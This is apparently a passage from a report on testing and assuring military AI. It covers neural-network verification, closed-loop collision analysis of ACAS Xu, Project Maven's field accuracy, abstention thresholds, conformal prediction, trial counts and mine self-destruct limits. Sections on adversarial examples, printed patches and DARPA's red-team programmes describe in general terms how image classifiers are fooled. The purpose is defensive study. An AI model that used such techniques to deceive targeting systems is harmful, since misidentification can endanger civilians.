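This means no single input may change by more than δ. At one of the five points tested, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but about four hours for δ = 0.1. A stronger guarantee covers a larger region, where more hidden units can switch between their two cases.

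### What current tools can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in its ranking, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won both years.

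The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. The competition still included the ten ACAS Xu properties, as 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

Other networks were much larger:

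| Benchmark | Purpose | Fitted numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a quadrotor's controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | turn advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | image classification by small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,528 |

These sizes can give too favourable an impression. The VGGNet16 benchmark had only 18 tasks, and some allowed a change to just one pixel. The transformers, which use the same kind of design as language models, had only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. But the organisers of some benchmarks removed the easiest images, so a tool's share of solved tasks there would understate its performance on ordinary images.

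Konstantin Kaulen's figures for a 2026 benchmark give a more representative success rate, because they cover complete test sets. He trained six image classifiers to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool settled 95 per cent of the 60,000 tasks. The other 2,994 took about 35 days of computing in total and produced no answer.

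Results for four of the classifiers show how much provable robustness reduces performance. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs. The permitted change is how far each colour value may move on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Classifier | Permitted change | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
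| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95 per cent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Training for provable robustness against a change of 2 reduced this to about 84 per cent, and against a change of 8 to 57 per cent. A buyer who insists on a proof may therefore get a network that makes many more mistakes in normal use.

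The wide CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than the narrower one but had fewer proofs, partly because more of its tasks timed out. If all the unfinished tasks had succeeded, it would have reached 74.6 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the narrower network. The wide network may be more robust, but the tool could not establish this in the time allowed.

### Correct advice at each step, collision at the end

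The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Proving them does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because the aircraft keeps moving and the advice can change every second. Checking whether it will requires a closed-loop analysis, which combines the network with a model of how the aircraft flies.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each command exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet of the intruder horizontally with no vertical separation.

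They simplified the problem by rounding the inputs to a grid before they reached the network, which left a finite number of inputs to try. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeping only the positions in which the network would have given the necessary command. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or they reached an encounter that began beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet.

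The first search divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. It usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters without the rounding, the original networks also failed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into danger. Such a turn would violate the first requirement of Auto GCAS, to do no harm.

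Another collision may have resulted from the way the system represents angles. When the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. In this encounter, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn when the angle jumped, a few seconds before the collision.

For comparison, Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical separation was changing, the rate was only about one in 21 million. These rates show how easily random testing can miss a fault that a systematic search finds quickly. They do not predict accidents in real traffic, because the encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and directions.

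The researchers obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour), which took 32 minutes on a large server. But most uncrewed aircraft fly far more slowly, and the proof applies only to the version of the system with rounded inputs. The original system had an unsafe encounter at 964 feet per second, just below the range the proof covers.

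Rounding the inputs could itself be a useful safeguard. It makes a network behave like a lookup table that doesn't have to be stored, so engineers can check every entry by running the network. Bak and Tran expect the rounding to reduce the controller's performance slightly. The method works for a few inputs but not for images. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 values, and even if each value could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2⁸¹¹² possible images.

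Other researchers look for a safety certificate, a function similar to the control barrier functions that keep an aircraft inside its safe set. The 2026 competition included certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. Tools had to prove that each certificate worked throughout the permitted range, not just near selected examples. In the quadrotor benchmark, the model of the aircraft is a small neural network trained to imitate its motion, so a proof might not hold for the real aircraft if the network imitates it poorly.

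A closed-loop proof also needs an assumption about the other aircraft. Bak and Tran note that no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision. It is reasonable to assume nobody will do this in civil airspace, but not in a war.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Mathematical proofs normally use exact numbers, while computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer has too few digits to store 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores from the same network.

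Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding error can invalidate a verified result. They found inputs that a network misclassified even though a verification program had proved that no such inputs existed. Reluplex was also vulnerable to rounding error. Its developers measured the error as it accumulated and restored the original equations when it became too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof.

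Rounding also makes it hard to judge the competition. Organisers used to let counterexamples miss a limit by a small amount, so one tool's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample had to meet the property's conditions exactly to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that results in borderline cases can still depend on the computer or software.

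Engineers can allow for small errors by proving a stricter property than they need. If a score must stay below 1.5, they can require a proof that it stays below 1.49. This reduces performance somewhat, because they may have to reject or retrain a network that would have been safe. They also need to know the largest possible rounding error on the computer the aircraft will carry.

The verification program may contain ordinary bugs too. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong claim that none exists is harder to detect. Some competition benchmarks therefore include hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers. Such checks are becoming more important as AI systems write more of the code. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

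### No formula for a civilian vehicle

Even a flawless proof covers only a property that engineers have specified mathematically. For ACAS Xu, they can express "close and directly ahead" as limits on distance and angle, but for a camera image they would have to use colour values. No known set of inequalities on those values separates all pictures of civilian vehicles from all pictures of military ones. If engineers had such a rule, they could use it to recognise the vehicles and would have little need for a neural network.

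Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they specify. The gap can arise because the environment is too varied to describe completely, or because machines are given decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. Identifying a civilian vehicle in a war can involve both problems, because the same lorry could be carrying food or ammunition.

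Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a picture that a person has labelled and check that the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of it. If the label is wrong, the proof shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer for all of those pictures. The proof also doesn't cover a vehicle photographed from another side.

The permitted changes can be extremely small. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. Its examples include a rotation of 0.00025 degrees and a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond.

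Text classifiers present a similar problem. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. Verification tools check whether the small network provably gives the right answer throughout a region containing several rewordings of a sentence. A successful proof does not cover the language model, which might place another rewording outside that region.

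### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Engineers can avoid writing a rule about pixels by generating the pixels from quantities they can measure. The LinearizeNN benchmark does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. One network produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network steers the aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can state a property in terms of position and heading. The proof covers every image that the first network can generate within the chosen ranges, but not real scenes that the first network cannot reproduce.

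With perception contracts, engineers instead divide the system into a part that interprets the sensors and a part that acts on the result, and state what the second part may assume about the first. Suppose they have proved that a drone can avoid an intruder if it starts to turn at least 5,000 feet away. If the contract says that the camera's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 400 feet, the drone can safely wait to turn until the estimate falls to 5,400 feet. The extra margin causes some unnecessary turns. If fog increases the error to 600 feet, the true distance could be only 4,800 feet, and the proof no longer applies.

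A contract can list conditions such as weather, sensor quality and processing delay. Zheng and colleagues warn that listing these does not guarantee that a learned component will satisfy them. The "unknown" output they recommend would help only if the component detects that the conditions no longer hold.

Engineers can support the error limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose they measure the camera's error on 999 test images and sort the errors from smallest to largest. There is then at least a 99 per cent probability that the error on the next image will be no greater than the 990th error. The method works for a network of any size. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition used a version of it.

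The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same conditions as the test images. An opponent can break that assumption by changing the camouflage on a vehicle. The 99 per cent is also an average over all the images, so performance could be much worse in one kind of weather. It would take almost a billion test images to reach a probability of 99.9999999 per cent, which would match the error rate of 10⁻⁹ used as a baseline for safety-critical systems.

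Finally, Zheng and colleagues propose using language models to help with the specification. The models would extract requirements from ordinary documents, turn them into formal statements and look for missing assumptions. People and conventional programs would then check that each draft is consistent, can be satisfied, and matches both the system's requirements and its observed behaviour.

This could save a lot of work, since few engineers can write formal specifications and a large system may need hundreds of them. But it assumes that somebody can recognise a requirement that is well formed but wrong. The second ACAS Xu property was consistent and precise, yet 35 networks violated it without doing anything their developers considered unsafe. A requirement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the network passes and no counterexample prompts anyone to recheck the requirement.

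## Recognising targets in images: accuracy, robustness and declining to answer

Nobody can write a formula that identifies a military vehicle from its pixels, so armed forces have to judge target-recognition software mostly by testing it. A typical program draws a box around each object it was trained to find, such as a tank or a missile launcher, in an overhead image from a drone or satellite. It gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An analyst may check the box before anyone acts on it, or the program may guide a weapon directly.

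Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage, is the best-known example. Training one of its programs might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. Maven's own platform leaves the decision to attack to a person, but the review says algorithms from the project now also run inside weapons, including an attack drone that could find and strike targets on its own.

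### Early results in the field

Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017, where they labelled clouds as flying school buses. The special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later saw some value in it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of its detections were wrong. In Afghanistan the next year, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

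In December 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described a test of a different program. At first the program had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 per cent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson found the high confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data.

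Maven's models had similar trouble in new places. Those with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that machine learning identifies patterns reliably only in conditions similar to those it was trained on.

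A single accuracy figure does not separate false detections from missed targets. The Economist reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area contained 50 launchers and Maven found 60 per cent of them, only 30 of its 1,030 detections, or about 3 per cent, would be real launchers.

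The US military kept using Maven because it saved a great deal of time and labour. Such savings can make a tool useful even if it is often wrong, provided people have time to discard its mistakes. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's developers ran the same video through it, Maven found him in less than a second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a US Army corps using Maven in artillery exercises matched the best firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

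More recent evidence comes mostly from users, who rarely publish test results. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He thought it worked well in large offensives, where targets are not hidden. His company makes semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate their performance. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

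### How small changes can flip an answer

An enemy might deliberately try to fool Maven, adding to the difficulties caused by snow and jungle. An image classifier combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so a change too slight for a person to notice can affect the result if it is made across all of them. If each of 10,000 pixels moves the classifier's score by only 0.001 in the same direction, the total is 10, which may be enough to change "tank" to "bus". Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

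The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the most damaging change within a permitted size, and the network then learns to label the altered image correctly. In symbols, engineers choose the network's fitted numbers θ to minimise the average of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The perturbation δ may change each pixel's value by at most ε. Training takes longer because every step includes a search. This training prepares the network only for the kind of change the engineers allowed.

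### What robustness costs

Adversarial training often makes a network worse on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation using a simple artificial data set. One feature of each object gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Many other features are faint and almost useless individually, but averaging them gives a very accurate answer.

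Suppose there are 900 faint features, each with an average value of +0.1 for a tank and −0.1 for a bus, and independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/√900, or about 0.033. For a tank, +0.1 is three standard deviations above zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9 per cent of the time. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 0.2 can turn +0.1 into −0.1, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1 per cent. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign.

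A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the adversary. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better on both counts in this setting. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and a classifier's ordinary error rate is e, its accuracy under attack is at most

e × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can have at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack. More data would not raise this limit, because the limit follows from the features.

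The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be less severe for real images. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that, in several standard image collections, pictures from different classes differed by more than the changes researchers usually permit in robustness tests, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. On this view, much of the lost accuracy comes from current training methods and limited data, and better methods could reduce the loss.

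TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, lets engineers choose how much accuracy to give up. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong about the unaltered image, or it may be right but so close to changing its answer that a permitted alteration is enough. TRADES therefore minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × max D(f(x), f(x′))

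The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises the largest difference D between the network's output for an image x and its output for any permitted alteration x′. A larger β generally makes the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. Setting β therefore trades safety against performance before the system has a threshold to adjust.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the loss of accuracy on unaltered images for all 186 models trained this way in four categories of the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 75.3 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The table covers three of the four categories.

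| Image collection | Ordinary accuracy of the ten most robust models | Their gap to the best ordinary classifier | Average gap between robust models and the same network trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 21.2 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 13.1 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because it compares versions of the same network, whereas the best ordinary classifier may also have a better design. It covers every robust model, including older and weaker ones, for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary version of exactly the same network. Only two robust models beat the ordinary version, each by about 0.4 points.

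Larger networks and more training data have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 increased with the size of the network and the training set, but levelled off near 90 per cent. Some of the remaining errors came from images altered so much that they also fooled people. No model in Bunzel's comparison comes close to 90 per cent, so the figure is best read as a projection.

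An army may not have enough data to do the same. *ARMOR* (2026) tested defences for aerial object detectors when training data is scarce, and found that adding adversarial training to an existing detector was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

### Patches, camouflage and the Pentagon's programmes

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern on an object that makes a detector overlook or mislabel it. Patches are a more realistic threat to a drone than edits to the pixels in its camera, which an enemy can rarely make. A patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, which makes an attack harder but also complicates the defence.

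ARMOR compared several defences against patches placed on objects. One relied on image compression and worked well against random patterns, but did little against patterns designed to fool the detector. The paper's own training method did much better, although its developers ran the comparison. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 printed patches and found that performance varied with the angle and the light. Defences that did well on digital images generally still worked on the photographs. One exception, which found and removed patches, often mistook people for patches and caused the detector to make errors. If a system relies on the image to avoid hitting people, a defence that removes them from it could be worse than no defence.

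Researchers disagree about how much this threat matters in war. RAND, a US research organisation, found that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research suggests, and that many proposed attacks have doubtful relevance outside the laboratory. Matviyuk's experience fits this view, since ordinary camouflage already defeats his drones more than half the time and requires no knowledge of the network. Buyers might therefore do better to spend on training images of camouflaged vehicles than on resistance to specially designed patterns. However, RAND's finding about hiding objects does not cover attacks that make a harmless object look like a target, which may put civilians at risk.

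DARPA has run two programmes on the subject. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), set out to develop broad defences to replace those that worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's researchers produced a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a set of images for testing defences against physical patches, and training materials. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA official Matt Turek said in March 2024, as the programme was winding down, that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no measurements of how well the defences worked.

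The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says in DARPA's announcement that there is no well-developed way to test deployed systems for such weaknesses.

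SABER is planned to last about two years, with nine months of exercises on uncrewed ground vehicles and then nine on drones. It covers conventional recognition and control networks, and DARPA (2025) told bidders that language models were outside its scope. The team will also examine the sensors, data links and training data, because an enemy could interfere with these instead of the network, as Bastian explained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The work is still under way. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026. Neither programme has yet established how often an enemy could fool a particular system in the field, which a commander would want to know.

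### Declining to answer

If engineers cannot prevent a network from making mistakes, they can add a fail-safe by having it abstain, or give no answer, when a mistake is likely. The program then passes the image to an analyst, or the weapon keeps searching without firing.

Two quantities describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of cases in which the program gives an answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If s(x) is the confidence score for image x and the program answers only when s(x) is at least t, then

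coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t)

selective risk = P(wrong answer | s(x) ≥ t)

Suppose a program detects 1,000 objects and labels each one a missile launcher, but 800 are launchers and 200 are other vehicles.

| Threshold | Answers | Launchers | Other vehicles | Coverage | Selective risk | Launchers passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 656 | 44 | 70% | 6.3% | 144 |
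| 0.95 | 400 | 392 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 408 |

A threshold of 0.80 avoids 156 errors and passes over 144 launchers, or slightly less than one launcher per error. Raising it to 0.95 avoids only 36 more errors and passes over another 264 launchers, more than seven per error. The higher threshold is justified only if attacking the wrong vehicle is more than about seven times as bad as missing a launcher. The table also omits any launchers the program never detected, which no threshold can recover.

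Declining to answer when confidence is low works only if the system's confidence scores are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If the Air Force's program had made 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9 each, about 750 would have been wrong. A threshold of 0.80 would have accepted all 1,000, and a threshold of 0.95 would have rejected them all, including the 250 or so that were correct.

The results also depend on how the rejected cases are handled. With the threshold at 0.80, an analyst would receive 300 of them, containing 144 launchers and 156 other vehicles. If analysts judged each correctly 84 per cent of the time, as in the Maven comparison, they would recover about 121 launchers and wrongly approve about 25 other vehicles. This estimate is optimistic, because the cases the program rejects are probably harder than average for people too. At ten seconds per image, reviewing all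 300 would take 50 minutes.

Analysts under pressure may check very little. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Passing doubtful cases to someone who approves everything would bring back all the errors the system had avoided by declining to answer.

An enemy can also exploit abstention. If looking strange is enough to make the program decline to answer, the enemy can cover a vehicle with an unfamiliar net without having to make it look like a bus. A drone hunting launchers would then lose an opportunity, which may be acceptable. But if an air-defence battery protecting a city abstains, a missile could get through, so abstention there is safe only if another sensor or a person can take over in time.

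### A statistical guarantee and its limits

Designers often choose thresholds by trial and error. Conformal prediction, which can put a limit on the error of a camera's distance estimate, also offers a more principled way to decide when a classifier should abstain. The classifier gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and engineers choose how often the set may leave out the correct label. The method works as follows:

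1. Engineers collect n labelled images that the network did not see in training.
2. For each image, they calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of sets without the correct label. This score is the cut-off q.
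4. For a new image, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th score. Suppose it is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. If the network gives "launcher" 0.90 and "fuel lorry" 0.08, the set contains only "launcher". If it gives them 0.55 and 0.40, the set contains both. A designer can require the system to abstain unless the set has exactly one label.

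The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are not calibrated. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the 999, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950. A bad network still meets the guarantee, but its sets contain many labels, so the system abstains more often.

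As with the distance estimate, the guarantee holds only on average, and here the average includes images on which the system abstains. Out of 1,000 new images, about 50 may get a set of labels that omits the correct one. If the system acts on the 400 images whose sets have a single label, and all 50 errors are among them, it will be wrong in 12.5 per cent of the cases where it acts. The system could also meet the 95 per cent target overall while mislabelling half of all ambulances, if ambulances are rare. Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for each class, but to reach 99 per cent for ambulances they need at least 99 labelled ambulance images.

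Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in any position. Suppose engineers set the cut-off at 0.7 because only 5 per cent of scores on desert images are above it. If the system then moves to a jungle where 40 per cent of scores are above 0.7, its sets will contain the correct label only 60 per cent of the time. The output may not show this, because a confident but wrong network still produces sets with one label.

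Statisticians have developed versions that can handle some shifts. One gives more weight to test images that resemble the new conditions, but engineers must know how the conditions differ. Another adjusts the cut-off whenever the system turns out to be wrong. This requires someone to find out quickly what each object really was, and in a war that information may arrive late or never.

### How many clean trials are enough?

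Suppose that testers want to show that a recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher less than once in 10,000 times. They try it on n civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. As with the 32 nuclear accidents, the highest error rate p that this record cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence comes from a short calculation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error. If any errors occur, they need more trials.

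| Errors in the test | Highest rate not ruled out | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The test can also reject a good system. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still have about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 trials. A buyer who insists on a perfect result would then have to reject it or pay for a longer test.

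The trials must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but if they all show the same lorry on the same road, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Testers need different vehicles, places, seasons and sensors, which are much harder to get than extra frames. A separate National Academies study, on testing AI for the US Air Force, found that the amount of testing needed depends as much on a system's users as on its developers. According to the study, users are likely to compare performance with what they had before AI. If analysts are wrong 16 per cent of the time, showing that a program is better takes far fewer trials than showing an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

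An adversary undermines this reasoning because the rule of three limits only the average error rate on the kinds of input tested. A program that fails on one image in a million could easily pass, but an enemy who can reproduce that image can make it fail every time. The ACAS Xu networks had the same weakness. Random simulations rarely revealed collisions that a systematic search found in under a minute.

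Retraining causes a different problem because it changes the network's weights, and the 30,000 clean trials were run on the old ones. A small update will usually leave most answers unchanged, but nobody can assume this for the rare cases the test was meant to cover. A team that retrains every month to keep up with new camouflage would need 30,000 trials a month to keep the same assurance. An army may have to choose between a program it has tested thoroughly and one that recognises the enemy's latest equipment.

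Reusing test images is cheaper, but the test gradually becomes less reliable because developers keep the versions that happen to do well on those images. In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. If 1,500 programs each had a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, about 75 of them would get through 30,000 trials without an error by luck. A team choosing among so many candidates needs new images for the final test.

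### Building a case from partial evidence

Engineers have three main ways to address these problems. One is simulation, which can produce thousands of images of a launcher in snow when real ones are scarce. However, 30,000 simulated trials without an error put an upper bound on the error rate only in the simulator. Testers need real images to check that simulated results match real ones, and 300 real trials without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100. Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving that there are none, since a single failure on a realistic image shows that something needs fixing.

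Another reply is staged fielding, in which an armed force starts with uses where mistakes do little harm and expands use as evidence builds up. Maven developed roughly this way. It began by marking objects in drone video in 2017, the Army began testing it for targeting in 2020, and by May 2022 it was helping to supply Ukraine with the locations of possible targets. Each stage can provide real images and examples of the system's errors, but only if somebody keeps them. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its patrol aircraft after every mission. Even good records from one stage may be a poor guide to performance in the next, as the move from Afghanistan to the Philippines showed.

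The third reply, an assurance case, brings the evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For a recogniser that advises an analyst, the smaller claims might be:

- In daylight over desert, with a named sensor, no more than 1 in 100 of the program's detections is false.
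- A detector recognises other conditions and makes the program abstain.
- The analyst has enough time to check each detection and approves no more than 1 in 10 of the false ones.
- The weapon cannot fire without the analyst's approval.

Together, the first and third claims imply that no more than 1 in 1,000 detections leads to a wrongful approval. By the rule of three, supporting both claims requires about 300 trials of the program and 30 of the analyst, all without an error, instead of 3,000 of the two together, although the combined confidence is somewhat lower. This saving depends on testing the analyst with false detections that the program actually produces, because those may also be the most likely to fool a person. If the analyst starts to accept everything, the limit rises back to 1 in 100.

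An assurance case makes such dependencies visible and can list which evidence becomes invalid after retraining or a move to new terrain. But it can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod fleet had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. He wanted people preparing safety cases to look for dangers instead of documenting a conclusion that everyone already believed. For a target recogniser, this means giving reviewers the time and authority to search for images on which it fails, and to keep it out of service when they find them.

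## Drones, boats and mines that lose contact with their operators

A target-recognition program can pass a doubtful image to an analyst only while the two are in contact. If a drone's radio link fails, its computer has to follow a fallback that its designers chose in advance. A landmine is out of contact from the moment soldiers lay it, and one treaty sets numerical limits on how often its fallback may fail.

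### Mines that have to stop working

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than 1 in 1,000 working after 120 days. The same limits apply to other anti-personnel mines outside marked areas. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to its UN treaty register entry, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

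It is tempting to multiply 10 per cent by 1 in 1,000 and conclude that only 1 mine in 10,000 may stay live. But the limit of 1 in 1,000 already covers both mechanisms. If they fail independently, then

P(live after 120 days) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(back-up fails)

0.001 = 0.1 × 0.01

The limits allow up to 1,000 out of 10,000 activated mines to remain in the ground after 30 days, and up to ten of those to be live after 120 days. A mine that only just meets the 30-day limit therefore needs a back-up that fails no more than 1 per cent of the time.

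Independence here means that whatever stops a mine from destroying itself does not make the back-up more likely to fail. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential part, such as a battery. This resembles the weak link in a nuclear weapon. A flat battery may prevent self-destruction, but it also disables the mine, so this shared cause makes the mine safer. Other shared causes are dangerous, such as a timer that never starts and so makes the battery drain far more slowly than planned. If one in ten failures to self-destruct had a cause like this, about 1.1 per cent of all the mines would stay live, eleven times the limit.

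As with the target recogniser and its analyst, testing the two mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials than the roughly 3,000 needed to test them together. But separate testing also assumes that the mechanisms fail independently, and only tests of complete mines can reveal a shared cause of failure.

With this safeguard, the defender's barrier largely disappears within a month. Civilians are also still in danger until the mines destroy themselves, and clearance teams cannot tell the ten live mines from the 990 dead ones, so they have to treat all 1,000 as live. Most states have gone further and joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans all anti-personnel mines.

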